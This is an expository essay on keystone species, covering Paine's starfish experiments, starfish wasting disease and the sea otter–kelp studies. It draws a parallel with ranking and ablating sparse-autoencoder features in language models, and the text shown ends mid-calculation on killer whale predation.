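# Keystone species and the gap between abundance and causal importance, in ecosystems and in neural networks

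## Keystone species and network features: the background

A keystone species has a large effect on its community, much larger than its abundance would suggest. The American ecologist Robert Paine coined the term in 1969, a few years after he began removing starfish from a strip of Pacific shore to see how the other animals and the seaweeds would respond. Ecologists have since applied it to sea otters, beavers, fig trees and a couple of hundred other organisms, though not always with the same meaning. The concept matters in practice because researchers who study only the most abundant species may overlook one that the others depend on.

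Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have a similar problem. A language model's internal activity divides into an enormous number of parts, called features. Measuring how often and how strongly a feature is active is easier than finding out what the model would do without it. Both fields use roughly the same test: they remove the species or feature and compare what happens with and without it.

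### Communities and abundance

An ecological community is the set of populations that live in one place and affect one another by eating, crowding, shading or sheltering each other. The observer partly decides where a community ends. Paine wrote that the populations in one "rarely if ever share common boundaries". Power, Estes and colleagues (2018) quote him in their memoir, *Robert T. Paine*, and add that a count of species can change when the observer looks at a different extent or a finer scale.

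Species compete when they need the same scarce resource. On rock between the tide marks, that resource is usually space, because mussels, barnacles, sponges and seaweeds all need a surface to hold on to. Paine (1966), in *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*, pointed out that an observer can see this shortage directly, which is rare in ecology. Unless something stops it, the best competitor for space spreads until little else has a foothold. A predator that eats large numbers of this competitor opens gaps where weaker ones settle, including species the predator never eats, so it can increase the number of species in a place.

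Paine's claim that a community's diversity depended on the feeding of one species was unusual in the 1960s. Most community ecologists then thought competition was the main influence on communities. In their account, similar species coexisted because they had divided up the food, the habitat or the hours of the day, and the resulting diversity kept the community stable.

Abundance means how much of a species there is. Ecologists measure it by counting individuals, often per square metre, by estimating the share of the surface a species covers, or by weighing its living tissue, called biomass. Surface cover suits seaweeds and sponges, whose individuals are hard to tell apart. The choice of measure can change how species rank. When Paine tallied what starfish ate at Mukkaw Bay, in Washington State, barnacles were the main prey by number, but the California mussel and a grazing mollusc called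 a chiton each supplied about three times as many calories as barnacles. In *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones*, Power, Tilman and colleagues (1996) chose biomass for most cases, so abundance in discussions of keystones usually means a species' share of the community's total biomass.

### How "keystone" got its meaning

Paine's 1966 paper describes what ecologists now call a removal experiment, in which researchers remove a species from one plot and compare that plot with one left alone. Paine kept the ochre starfish off about eight metres of shoreline, and the number of species he counted there fell from fifteen to eight. The paper does not use the word keystone, but Lafferty and Suchanek (2016), in *Revisiting Paine’s 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment*, found that 22% of the works that cite it do so for the keystone concept. The idea of a disproportionate effect does appear in the paper,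 but in a discussion of predatory snails in the Gulf of California. Paine wrote that if predation high in the food web helps to maintain diversity, these snails would affect the community "out of proportion to their abundance".

The name came three years later. According to Quanta Magazine's *Ecologists Struggle to Get a Grip on ‘Keystone Species’* (2024), the paleoecologist Estella Leopold suggested to Paine that a powerful concept deserved an evocative name. He took the term from architecture, where the keystone is the wedge-shaped stone at the top of an arch that keeps the arch from falling. In a short 1969 note, he called certain populations "the keystone of the community's structure" and wrote that they might be unimportant as transformers of energy, meaning that little of the community's food might pass through them.

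One of the two cases in that note now looks weak. Paine proposed that a large snail, the triton, had kept a coral-eating starfish in check on the Great Barrier Reef until souvenir hunters took too many tritons. Nobody had tested this by removing tritons from a plot. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker (2012), in *The keystone species concept*, point out that a triton eats only about one of these starfish a week, and that outbreaks came back in 1979, 1994 and 2003 although the snail had been legally protected since 1969.

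Through the 1970s and 1980s, use of the term "keystone" grew faster than the experimental work behind it. Mills, Soule and Doak (1993), in *The Keystone-Species Concept in Ecology and Conservation*, sorted its uses into five kinds: predators, prey, plants that feed many animals, animals that pollinate or carry seeds, and species such as the beaver that rebuild the habitat. These kinds could have opposite effects on the number of species. Paine's starfish raised it. The theorist Robert Holt had used "keystone" for a prey animal so prolific that it increases the number of predators, which then wipe out more vulnerable prey. He gave the snowshoe hare in Newfoundland as a possible case, with lynx as the predator and the arctic hare as the loser. Removing a keystone of that sort increases the number of species in the community. Mills and colleagues concluded that the term was poorly defined and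 that conservation policy should not rest on it.

In December 1994 the Stanford ecologist Hal Mooney brought Paine and others who had worked on keystone species to Hilo, Hawaii, to agree on a definition. They decided that a keystone species has a large effect on its community or ecosystem, and one much larger than its abundance would predict. The definition no longer required a predator, so a pollinator or a disease could qualify.

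The 1996 definition by Power and colleagues requires a keystone species to have an effect that is both large and disproportionate to its abundance. To illustrate the first requirement, they imagined a cold virus that made wildebeest sneeze. Its effect might be huge for its tiny mass, but it would not qualify, because sneezing wildebeest change little else. A distemper virus that killed off lions might qualify. The second requirement excludes dominant species, such as forest trees, giant kelp and prairie grass, whose large effects are in line with their large abundance. To measure this, they proposed community importance, which is the proportional change in a community trait when a species is lost, divided by that species' proportional abundance.

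A third term, foundation species, now usually means a species that provides the physical habitat in which many others live. The mussels in Paine's experiment are an example. Lafferty and Suchanek report that more than 300 species live on, under and among them.

The term "keystone" kept spreading after the Hilo workshop. Quanta Magazine reports that Ishana Shukla, then a graduate student, looked for a list of keystone species in 2021, found none, and compiled her own list of 230 species from 157 studies. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker partly blame the definition, which sets no threshold for a disproportionate effect. Most species make up a very small part of their community's biomass, so almost any top predator can qualify. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker would rather define a keystone as any species "of demonstrable importance for ecosystem function". That definition is easier to apply, but it drops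 the comparison with abundance, which distinguished keystone species from other important species.

### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands long. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update to every list and adds it on. One part of the layer, attention, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and another part works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed along the way are called the model's activity.

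A neuron is a unit in the part of the layer that processes each token separately. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function that keeps most negative values at or near zero, and outputs one number, its activation. Researchers initially hoped that each neuron would represent one recognisable thing. Some come close, but many others are active on a mix of unrelated text, such as legal citations, Korean and the names of fish.

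The usual explanation is that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing a direction in its activity instead of its own neuron. A feature, in this sense, is a direction that researchers treat as one unit of meaning or function. For example, two neurons can represent three features. If the activity is a point on a plane, with neuron 1 as the horizontal axis and neuron 2 as the vertical, and, for simplicity, both neurons can go negative, the features can have directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Neuron 1 then changes whenever any of the three is active, so anyone who studies it alone finds three meanings in it. The features can still be told apart when only one is active. If the second is active at strength 1, measuring the activity along each direction gives 1 for the second feature and −0.5 for the other two, and discarding the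 negative values leaves the right answer. But if the first and second are both active at strength 1, the measurement is 0.5 for each, so the scheme works to the extent that features are rarely active at the same time.

To get the features back out, researchers train a second, auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes the model's activity at one point, a list of numbers $x$, and rewrites it as a sum

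$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n .$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, each $d_i$ is one of the $n$ directions in a dictionary, and $f_i \ge 0$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this token. Training minimizes the error in reconstructing $x$ and, in the classic version, also penalizes the sum of the $f_i$, so that only a few features are nonzero on each token. The dictionary usually has many more directions than there are neurons.

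This sum gives two measures of abundance. Activation frequency is the share of tokens on which $f_i$ is above zero. Activation magnitude is how large $f_i$ is on those tokens.

### Ablation, and why anyone has to rank

Ablation is the network counterpart of removing a species. The researcher sets a neuron or feature to zero, or to some other reference value, runs the rest of the model, and compares the output with that of the unmodified model on the same text. The causal effect is the change in a specified output measure. The unmodified model serves as the control, and it is a closer match than any control plot on a shoreline can be in a species-removal experiment.

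In an invented example, a model is partway through some dialogue, and its score for a closing quotation mark is 9 points above its score for any other token. Feature A is active on 40% of all tokens. Its magnitude here is 8, and each unit adds 0.05 to that lead. Feature B is active only near the end of a quotation, on about one token in 200. Its magnitude is 2, and each unit adds 2 points. Setting A to zero reduces the lead from 9 to 8.6, while setting B to zero reduces it to 5. A is active more often and has a larger magnitude, but B has ten times its effect. The measured effect also depends on the reference value. If the researcher holds A at its average, say 7, instead of at zero, its effect shrinks from 0.4 to 0.05. In real models, later layers also respond to the change, and other components may take over part of the missing one's role. Other species on a shore may do the same, and in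 both settings this is called compensation.

Some researchers have hoped to list and describe every feature in a model. Anyone worried that a model might deceive its users could then look up the relevant features and see when they become active, without waiting for a bad output. No such list exists. A larger dictionary trained on the same activity tends to split some entries into finer ones and add others that the smaller dictionary lacked, and every dictionary leaves some of the activity unexplained. It is usually harder to say what counts as one feature than what counts as one species.

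Even incomplete dictionaries for large models run to millions of features, too many to study one by one. At five minutes each, a million features would take one person about forty working years to read through. Other language models can draft the descriptions, but somebody still has to decide which ones to check. Ablating each of a million features on a thousand texts takes a billion runs of the model. Researchers can reduce the number of runs by using an attribution score, which only estimates a feature's causal effect, from the gradient (the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes), without carrying out the ablation. Ecologists face a similar problem. Fifteen species can be removed in more than 32,000 combinations, and Power and colleagues called the number of treatments in a full experimental analysis prohibitive for most communities.

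So people rank the features and study those near the top. Frequency and magnitude of activation are the obvious criteria, since both are available once the SAE has run over a body of text. Mills and colleagues similarly worried that ecologists, who choose which species to test partly by judgement, leave others of similar importance unexamined. Does ranking by activity leave out features that matter to what the model does? If so, can ablation find them?

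## Paine's starfish removals and what later losses of starfish showed

Much of ecologists' confidence in removal as a test of a species' importance comes from Paine's starfish experiment on one strip of rock in Washington State. He described it in about a page of a paper mostly about food webs in Washington, Mexico and Costa Rica. By his death in 2016, more than 2,900 papers had cited the paper, and Lafferty and Suchanek found that most of them cited it for the experiment.

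### The strip at Mukkaw Bay

In June 1963 Paine began prying ochre starfish (*Pisaster ochraceus*) off a strip 8 metres long and 2 metres high, and he kept it clear of starfish from then on. He used the stretch next to it as the control. From time to time he ran lines across both strips and recorded which larger invertebrates and seaweeds lay along the lines, and how densely.

The control strip looked the same throughout. A band of adult mussels, acorn barnacles and goose barnacles crossed the middle of the shore. The rock below held young animals of those three species, clumps of a second acorn barnacle, a few anemones, two kinds of chiton, two kinds of limpet, four seaweeds, a sponge, and a sea slug that browses on the sponge. Paine names fifteen species in all.

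The second acorn barnacle spread over the cleared strip within a summer, and by September it occupied 60 to 80% of the available space. By the following June, small, fast-growing mussels and goose barnacles were crowding it out, and Paine expected the strip to end up as a mussel bed with a few clumps of goose barnacles. He now counted eight species. The total mass of living things had risen, and he thought it would keep rising until the mussels reached full size.

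The starfish had prevented all this by clearing space as they fed. One starfish can take 20 to 60 barnacles off the rock at once, which leaves a bare patch. A predatory snail on the same shore bores into barnacles one at a time and leaves the empty shells in place, so it opens hardly any space. These snails became 10 to 20 times denser in the strip cleared of starfish, but the other species still disappeared.

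Starfish do not eat several of the species that declined. As barnacles and then mussels covered the rock, three of the four seaweeds died out or were dying out because they had no surface to grow on. The fourth, which grows on other organisms, remained. The chitons and larger limpets, which graze, lost both their space and their food and moved elsewhere. The sponge also lost its space, the sea slug disappeared with it, and the anemones became fewer, though starfish eat none of these three.

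He had also recorded 1,049 items that the starfish ate at Mukkaw Bay over a year. More records like these, however many, would not have included the sea slug. Chitons were a major food of the starfish, so from diet alone one would expect them to benefit from its removal, but they left too once the starfish were gone.

### The limits of a single strip

The design's obvious weakness is that it had one cleared strip and one control. Any two stretches of shore differ a little, and with only one of each, there is no way to tell how often two strips that both kept their starfish would differ by seven species. Paine gave no margin of error and could not have calculated one from this design.

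Chance is still a poor explanation. Barnacles covered the strip cleared of starfish within about three months, and mussels followed. Neither happened on the adjacent strip, which presumably received the same larvae. The direction of the effect seems clear, but its size is much less certain.

Paine also counted the eight species before events on the strip had reached an equilibrium, as he noted. Many of these organisms live a long time, and in 1966 the complete mussel bed was still a prediction.

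Paine also compared the food webs of the three places. The part of the web he mapped had 45 species in the northern Gulf of California, where a different starfish was the top predator, 11 at Mukkaw Bay, and 8 in Costa Rica, where there was no such predator and small mussels and barnacles covered the rock. This fits his idea, but shores so far apart differ in many ways besides starfish. Paine checked some of the other explanations. The richest site had the most variable water temperature, which counts against the idea that a stable climate produces diversity, and he saw no difference in the shape of the rock that would explain the ranking. But he had no figures for how much plant growth supported the two southern webs, and the Costa Rican data came from five days of observation, so the comparison would be weak without the removal experiment.

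Paine later told Lafferty and Suchanek that the 1966 paper was "a rush job characteristic of an eager assistant professor". He began to think the finding was general only after a sabbatical in New Zealand, where he studied a similar shore and got a similar result. His fuller account, published in 1974, tied the starfish to a visible feature of the shore, the lower edge of the mussel bed. According to *Marine heatwave and keystone predator loss drive broad-scale decline and hinder recovery* (Gerraty, Cox-Ammann and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes this and related experiments, heat and drying out stop mussels from living higher up, while starfish stop them from living lower down.

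Other researchers have since repeated the removal on many parts of the Pacific coast. Moritsch and Raimondi (2018), in *Reduction and recovery of keystone predation pressure after disease-related mass mortality*, report that mussel cover increases in such experiments when starfish numbers stay very low for long enough. Some ecologists have also added starfish to a shore, after which the larger mussels disappeared, total mussel cover fell, and other prey species increased. A side effect of the removal work, such as people trampling the rock every few weeks, could produce a change after a removal, but it could hardly produce the opposite change after an addition.

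### The species that live among mussels

Paine's eight species were the ones he could see on his lines. In 1966 he noted that he had no data on the small animals, although the surface was changing from a patchy mat of seaweed to a mesh of byssal threads, the tough fibres with which mussels anchor themselves. In the 1974 paper he made explicit that he was counting only species that held "primary" space, meaning rock that was bare or had only a crust of coralline seaweed on it. He excluded species living on or among the shells of barnacles and mussels, and wrote that nobody had yet studied them adequately.

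Between July 1974 and July 1976, Thomas Suchanek took 54 samples, each covering about a tenth of a square metre, from mussel beds at Tatoosh Island and nearby Shi Shi in Washington. The samples held more than 389,000 individuals of 304 species. Some grew on the shells and others lived in the silt underneath, but most moved about in the gaps between mussels, including worms, small snails, crustaceans, sea cucumbers and a few fish.

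When Lafferty and Suchanek compared these figures with Paine's, the starfish's effect on diversity reversed. Where starfish keep mussels off the rock, Lafferty and Suchanek list 15 to 18 species holding primary space, or about 45 including the species that live attached to those. (The 18 is higher than Paine's 15 partly because it includes the starfish itself.) Where starfish are nearly absent, about 8 species hold primary space, but the whole community has more than 300. Removing the starfish therefore about halves the number of species on the rock surface and multiplies the number in the community by six or seven, because the mussels crowd some species off the rock but provide habitat for hundreds of others.

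This comparison is rougher than the figures suggest. The count of 300 species comes from established beds at other sites, high, middle and low on the shore, not from Paine's cleared strip. Pooling 54 samples from four sites will always turn up more species than one pair of strips. A fair test would count every species, including worms, in cleared and uncleared plots of the same size. I would expect the direction of the difference to hold in that test for the low rock alone, because the gap is so wide.

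A harder problem is where to draw the edges of the community. Paine's control strip already had a mussel band across its middle, and many of the species that live among mussels were presumably in it. When the starfish go, the mussel bed spreads downwards and these species spread with it. A count of the low rock alone will show a large gain in species, but a count of the whole shore may show few new ones, and some losses among the seaweeds and grazers that lived below the mussels.

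Both counts are correct, but they measure different things, and ecologists have mostly cited the count of species holding primary space as if it covered all species. Lafferty and Suchanek found that only 1% of the papers citing the 1966 experiment specify that it was about species holding primary space, and 0.5% mention that mussels are habitat for other species. They argue that the result applies to another system only if the dominant competitor there is not a foundation species, or if the species it shelters are left out of the count. The starfish is a keystone species by either count, because the 1996 definition does not specify the direction of the effect, but the sign of a score such as community importance would depend on which count is used.

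### Exposed and sheltered shores

The effect of the starfish also varies from shore to shore. In a 1994 study, Bruce Menge, an early student of Paine's, and his colleagues compared wave-exposed and sheltered sites in Oregon. They found that starfish strongly controlled the mussels on exposed headlands but had weaker effects at sheltered sites.

His group began measuring predation directly at two Oregon sites in 1990 and later added four more. *Sea Star Wasting Disease in the Keystone Predator Pisaster ochraceus in Oregon* (Menge, Cerny-Chipman and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. The researchers move clumps of 4 to 6 cm mussels into five pairs of plots at a site and hold them down with mesh for four to six weeks, until they reattach. They then toss a coin to decide which plot in each pair gets a complete steel fence, which keeps starfish out. The other gets a partial fence, which lets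 starfish in but should have much the same side effects on water and shade. The researchers count the surviving mussels every two to four weeks.

Unlike the 1963 strip, this design has several plots of each kind, assigned at random. But it measures only the rate at which starfish eat mussels, not what happens to the rest of the community. Before 2014 the rate was highest around Cape Perpetua, intermediate around Cape Blanco and lowest around Cape Foulweather. Each site tended to keep its own rate from year to year until about 2009.

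Even at a site with a high rate of predation, starfish are a keystone species only if mussels can take over when the starfish are gone. That requires enough mussel larvae to arrive and settle. It also requires that nothing else removes the mussels. Storm waves tear holes in mussel beds, and on northern shores drifting logs batter them. Where waves and logs already keep the rock open, losing the starfish may change little. Removing a species from one strip of shore therefore shows its effect only under that strip's conditions, including its waves and supply of larvae.

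### The wasting disease

Starting in 2013, a disease removed starfish on a coastwide scale, much as Paine had removed them from 16 square metres of shore. Starfish from Alaska to Baja California developed lesions, twisted their arms and lost them, came loose from the rock and fell apart, sometimes within hours. The disease affected at least twenty species, and the ochre starfish was among the worst hit. Ecologists had been watching many of these shores for decades, so they had records from before the outbreak.

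The disease appeared in Oregon in April 2014. Menge and colleagues had surveyed the shore there for years, and they now returned as often as every few days, recording the condition of starfish more than 70,000 times. They found that starfish density fell by roughly 60 to 84%, depending on the site.

In the fenced plots, predation on mussels dropped sharply in the summer of 2014 at every site except Port Orford Heads, even where many healthy-looking starfish remained in midsummer. The earlier differences between the capes disappeared. Menge and colleagues think the disease may have changed how starfish behaved before symptoms were visible. If so, the number of starfish was for a while a poor guide to how much they were eating.

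Starfish counts were misleading in another way during the recovery. Between autumn 2014 and spring 2015, young starfish appeared in Oregon at 7 to 300 times the previous year's level. Fewer larvae than usual had settled, so a larger share must have survived. Menge and colleagues suspect that adults normally eat the small barnacles and mussels that young starfish need. The surge brought total density back up, and at nearly all sites density was slightly higher in 2015 than in 2014.

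But young starfish are small and eat little. Moritsch and Raimondi compared counts and biomass at monitoring sites from San Diego to Alaska in 2015 to 2017 with averages from before the disease. Counts were approaching their old level, but biomass remained low. They considered biomass the better proxy for predation because larger starfish eat larger mussels and more of them. By their fitted formula, a starfish measuring 100 mm from its centre to the tip of an arm weighs about 200 grams, and one measuring 30 mm weighs about 12 grams. If ten of the smaller animals replace ten of the larger ones, the count stays the same but biomass falls by 94%. An ochre starfish needs three to five years of good feeding to reach adult size, so predation recovers well after the count does.

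### Where the mussels spread

If starfish stop mussel beds from extending further down the shore, the lower edge of the beds should have moved down after 2013 and the upper edge should have stayed where it was. Moritsch (2021), in *Expansion of intertidal mussel beds following disease-driven reduction of a keystone predator*, followed vertical rock walls at six sites in central California for four years and found that the lower edge moved down by an average of 18.7 cm, while the upper edge did not move.

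The change varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 15.8 cm, so at some places the bed probably hardly moved. The beds grew most where the most young mussels were settling. They did not grow more where there had been more starfish before the disease, although the simplest version of Paine's account predicts that the sites that lost the most predators would change the most. Across 33 sites along the whole coast, however, Moritsch found larger gains in mussel cover where starfish had been denser before the outbreak, but no relation between those gains and how far starfish density had changed. One possible explanation is that losing the starfish allows the bed to spread, and the supply of young mussels determines how far.

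The mix of species on the rock below the mussels stayed much the same over the four years, though they had less room, whereas seven species had disappeared from Paine's strip. The difference might be because his strip was only 2 metres high, small enough for the mussels to fill, or because some starfish survived the disease.

Gerraty and colleagues studied a longer stretch of coast, from central Oregon to central California, using surveys of 13 sites from before and after the outbreak. In each survey, workers identified whatever lay under about 1,100 points on a fixed grid. Mussel cover rose by an average of 7.5 percentage points, and the lower edge of the mussels' range dropped by 13 cm. Again, the upper edge did not change significantly. Starfish biomass at the sites fell to less than half its earlier level during the outbreak, then recovered to about three quarters of that level.

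The study focused mainly on the sea palm, a small kelp that grows on wave-beaten rock and dies back every year. Each new generation needs gaps in the mussel bed. The average density of sea palms fell from 56 per square metre before 2015 to under 4 in 2015 and 2016, then recovered only to 12. Repeated photographs from five sites showed that mussels had spread onto rock that sea palms used to cover.

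The loss of starfish cannot fully explain the decline of the sea palms, because an exceptional marine heatwave struck the same coast between 2014 and 2016. Sea palms tolerate warm water badly in the laboratory, and the crash came quickly, with the worst losses in the south. Gerraty and colleagues conclude that heat killed most of the sea palms and that mussels, with fewer starfish to eat them, then hindered their recovery. This is plausible, but the evidence that mussels hindered recovery is weaker. The starfish plots, survey grids and sea palm plots were near one another but separate, up to 200 metres apart. In a preprint of the paper, Gerraty and colleagues state that the analysis is correlative and lacks experimental controls. The heat may also have helped the mussels by killing seaweeds that had occupied the rock.

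On Vancouver Island, at the cooler end of the range, another team found that sea palms were stable over the same years. Gerraty and colleagues suggest that waves and drifting logs do much of the mussel clearing there, so the kelp depends less on starfish.

In 2016, before much of this evidence was in, Menge and colleagues predicted a "mosaic" in which mussels would take over the low shore at some sites but not others, depending on waves, the supply of young mussels and the other predators present. They expected many of the low shore's seaweeds and animals to survive a takeover because they also live in deeper water, but warned that a few species that live only between the tides might disappear from those shores. The results so far look more like the mosaic than a coastwide repeat of Mukkaw Bay, although four to ten years is a short time for a mussel bed and the coast may still be changing.

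The natural removal was much larger than Paine's, and researchers learned much more from it about variation between places. It was in one respect a worse test of cause, because Paine chose which strip lost its starfish, while the disease left no untouched region that could serve as a control and arrived just before the heatwave.

### Mussels, starfish and sea otters at Monterey

The same uncertainty affects the most far-reaching claim based on the die-off. Smith, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Keystone interdependence*, studied the Monterey Peninsula in California, where sea otters live in the kelp forests just offshore. They combined grid surveys of four rocky shores with otter censuses and years of records of what individual otters brought up from their dives.

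The mussels gained more here than on the coast as a whole. Cover rose from 5.4% in 2009–2012 to 18.4% in 2013–2021, and average mussel size rose from about 38 to 48 mm. The bed also extended further down the shore, where otters can reach it more easily. Otters spent about 7% of their feeding effort on mussels before the disease and 17.7% afterwards. The local population rose from an average of 373 independent otters in 2000–2012 to 535 in 2014–2024.

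Smith and colleagues infer that the loss of the starfish, a keystone predator on the shore, helped another keystone predator in the neighbouring kelp forest. If they are right, someone who counted only the species on the rock would have missed one of the larger consequences of that loss.

The timing makes the case less clear, because the otters began to increase in 2014 but did not start eating more mussels until 2016. An outbreak of sea urchins, which otters also eat, began in 2014, so Smith and colleagues credit urchins with starting the increase and mussels with helping to sustain it. The study had no comparison shore where starfish had survived. It also had no starfish counts at these sites for 2008 to 2012, the years just before the disease, so the researchers filled the gap by extending an earlier growth curve. Some otters may have moved in from areas further offshore where observers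 could not see them.

To separate the contributions of mussels and urchins, the researchers modeled how an otter chooses its food. They assumed that an otter takes the most rewarding prey it encounters, and they fitted the model to the observed diets. They then reran it with mussels, urchins or both held at their 2007 to 2012 levels. The otters' energy intake fell after 2013 because they were finding fewer of their best prey, such as abalone and crabs. In the model, it would have fallen further without the extra mussels, particularly between 2016 and 2019, and further still without both the extra mussels and the extra urchins. The mussels therefore seem to have softened the decline in the otters' food supply. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption about how otters choose prey, since nobody could test it directly by removing the mussels.

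Smith and colleagues expect the surplus of mussels to be temporary. Once starfish again control the lower shore, the extra mussels should dwindle, but perhaps slowly, because many have grown too large for a starfish to eat. Otters will probably keep eating those.

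## Sea otters, urchins and kelp: inferring a cause without a controlled removal

Paine could keep starfish off a strip of rock by hand, but ecologists could not realistically clear a bay of sea otters, which swim long distances, live in groups of thousands along some coasts, and have been protected by an international treaty since 1911. To learn how otters affect a community, ecologists had to compare places that had already lost them with places that still had them, and work out whether the otters explained the difference.

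Sea urchins are among sea otters' preferred prey. Urchins graze on kelp, the large brown seaweeds that form underwater forests on rocky coasts. If otters keep urchins scarce, kelp should grow thickly. Without otters, urchins should multiply and strip the rock, leaving an urchin barren. An effect that passes down a food chain like this is called a trophic cascade.

### Islands that had lost their otters

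Fur hunters had nearly wiped out the sea otter before the 1911 treaty. The few surviving groups then grew and spread, but at very different rates. By about 1970 some of the Aleutian Islands, the chain that runs west from Alaska, had many otters and others had none.

James Estes began working on one of these islands, Amchitka, in 1970. Estes, Danner and colleagues (2004), in *Complex Trophic Interactions in Kelp Forest Ecosystems*, recall that Estes first expected light and nutrients to limit the kelp, kelp to limit the urchins, and urchins to limit the otters. But Paine and Robert Vadas had just shown by experiment that grazing urchins limit kelp. Since otters eat urchins, Estes decided to compare islands with and without otters.

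Estes and Palmisano (1974), in *Sea otters*, concluded that otters control the plant-eating invertebrates of the western Aleutians, and that where otters are gone, grazing increases and eventually destroys the large seaweeds. Palmisano, O'Clair and Nakatani (1975), in *Ecology of Intertidal Benches of Amchitka Island, Alaska*, compared Amchitka, which had a dense otter population, with Attu and Shemya, which had none. Around Amchitka the urchins were small, sparse and mostly confined to hiding places, and the kelp beds were extensive. Around the other two islands urchins were abundant, and there was no kelp below the tide line.

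Barnacles and mussels, which live between the tide marks, were scarce at Amchitka and abundant on the islands without otters, because offshore kelp beds weaken the waves and let sediment settle, which is bad for these animals. Palmisano and colleagues thought that otters increase the number of species where kelp provides food and shelter, and reduce it on the exposed rock of the shore. As with Paine's starfish, whether the predator raises or lowers diversity depends on which part of the community is counted.

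### What three islands could not settle

Amchitka, Attu and Shemya differ in more than their otters. One island might have colder water, more nutrients or a larger supply of urchin larvae. Amchitka was also the site of underground nuclear tests in 1969 and 1971, and Palmisano and colleagues worked under the programme that assessed the tests' effects on marine life. The tests are unlikely to have caused the kelp forest, but they show that the island with otters was unusual in other ways. Because only one island had otters, the comparison lacked replication, as did Paine's single pair of strips.

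Estes and colleagues reply that the physical environment hardly varies across the region and that all the key species except otters occur at every island. This makes their interpretation more plausible, but it relies on a judgement that the islands are similar enough to compare, and it is hard to check every physical difference that might matter.

Kelp also helps otters, so cause might run the other way. *Growth and equilibrium in sea otter populations* (Estes, 1990) describes how a growing otter population reduces grazing, after which kelp beds spread, the fish that live in them increase, and those fish support more otters. *Sea otter predation and community organization in the western Aleutian Island, Alaska* (Estes, Smith and Palmisano, 1978) reports that sparse otter populations ate mainly urchins and molluscs, while dense ones also ate a lot of fish. Someone who saw only that otters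 and kelp occur together might conclude that otters gather where kelp already grows.

Otters were missing from Attu and Shemya because hunters had killed them and no others had yet arrived. Neither fact has an obvious connection with kelp, which gives some support to the inference that the otters' absence caused the difference in kelp between islands. That inference would fail if the surviving otters had recolonised the islands with the best kelp first.

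Comparing depths at a single island, Amchitka, avoids the differences between islands. Dayton (1975), in *Experimental Studies of Algal Canopy Interactions in a Sea Otter-Dominated Kelp Community*, sampled a reef there at different depths. Between 12 and 21 metres he found thick kelp and roughly 25 to 45 urchins per square metre. Below 21 metres he found about 120 urchins per square metre and very little leafy seaweed. He inferred that otters at Amchitka do not feed effectively below about 18 to 20 metres. The climate and the otter population were the same at every depth, so neither can explain the change. Light fades with depth, so it can explain at least part of the change, and Dayton thought that dim light and grazing both limited the deep seaweed.

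### Random sites, and otters coming back

Two decades after the first comparison, Estes and Duggins (1995) tested its findings on a much larger scale in *Sea otters and kelp forests in Alaska*. They surveyed five locations with otters and four without, in the Aleutians and in southeast Alaska, more than a thousand kilometres to the east. They chose 153 sites at random within these locations and counted urchins and kelp in 20 randomly placed sampling frames at each site.

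Choosing sites at random matters because a diver who believes in the otter effect may unintentionally pick the barest seabed on an island without otters and the thickest forest on an island with them. When Estes and Duggins plotted kelp density against urchin biomass for each site, sites with and without otters overlapped only slightly in the Aleutians and not at all in southeast Alaska.

They were right to use biomass as well as the number of urchins. In the Aleutians, small urchins can be very numerous even where otters have been common for decades, because otters prefer large ones. An urchin 40 mm across weighs about twelve times as much as one 15 mm across, according to a formula that other researchers fitted to a related Alaskan species. A seabed can therefore have a hundred urchins per square metre and still have kelp, if nearly all of them are small.

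Estes and Duggins also followed sites for between 3 and 15 years. Some had otters throughout, some had none, and otters were returning to the rest as their range expanded. The third group provides the better test of cause because rock, depth and exposure to waves stay the same when otters arrive, so each site can be compared with itself before and after.

Urchins and kelp changed little at most sites where otters were always present or always absent. The exception was Torch Bay in southeast Alaska, where patchy disturbances made kelp vary from year to year and urchins from site to site. Where otters returned, urchins declined and kelp increased, as the researchers had predicted. If a change in the climate or the ocean had caused these changes, it should also have affected the other sites over the same years.

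Urchin biomass fell by nearly 100% in southeast Alaska, where kelp spread abruptly, but by only 50% in the Aleutians, where kelp increased much less and more slowly. Estes and Duggins attributed the difference to the supply of young urchins and the otters' preference for large ones. In the Aleutians, many young urchins settle that are too small to interest otters, so grazing continues. In southeast Alaska, few settle, so hardly any urchins remain once otters have eaten the large ones.

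### The killer whale years

By the late 1980s otters had recovered to near their maximum numbers in much of southwest Alaska, and researchers expected the increase to continue. But nearly all the islands that had seemed full in 1965 had lower counts in 1992. Estes and his colleagues did not at first treat this as strong evidence of a decline, because the survey methods might have differed. Then otter numbers fell rapidly around Adak, an island where the researchers were still working. In a 2000 survey, otter density throughout the Aleutians was an estimated 5 to 10% of what the islands could probably support.

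This loss was the reverse of the recolonisation that Estes and Duggins had followed. Divers had records from before it, having monitored Amchitka since the early 1970s and Adak since 1987. Through the 1980s both had dense kelp and few urchins, but by the time divers returned to Adak in 1997 and Amchitka in 1999, urchins had eaten most of the kelp. Across the western Aleutians, otter numbers fell by about 90%, then urchin biomass rose ninefold and nearly 90% of the kelp disappeared.

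What killed the otters matters because something that harmed otters and kelp separately would make it look as if losing the otters had harmed the kelp. Estes and colleagues found little evidence for the usual causes of death. Starving otters leave emaciated carcasses on beaches, but hardly any appeared. The surviving otters were heavier for their length than before, which suggests that they had plenty to eat. Veterinarians found no sign of disease in 66 live animals, and contaminant levels were low. Nobody reported nearly enough hunting to explain the deaths.

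Killer whales were the remaining explanation. Observers had rarely seen them near these shores in the 1970s and 1980s, but saw them much more often in the early 1990s and watched several attacks on otters. At Adak, otters did not decline in several shallow lagoons that killer whales could not enter.

One objection was that people should have seen far more attacks if killer whales were eating tens of thousands of otters. Estes and colleagues estimated how many kills their field crews should have seen between 1991 and 1997. The decline in the area where they worked required 40,728 deaths beyond the normal number. Crews were in the field for 41.2% of the hours in the period, and an observer could see about 1 km of a 3,327 km coastline, or 0.03% of it. The expected number of sightings is

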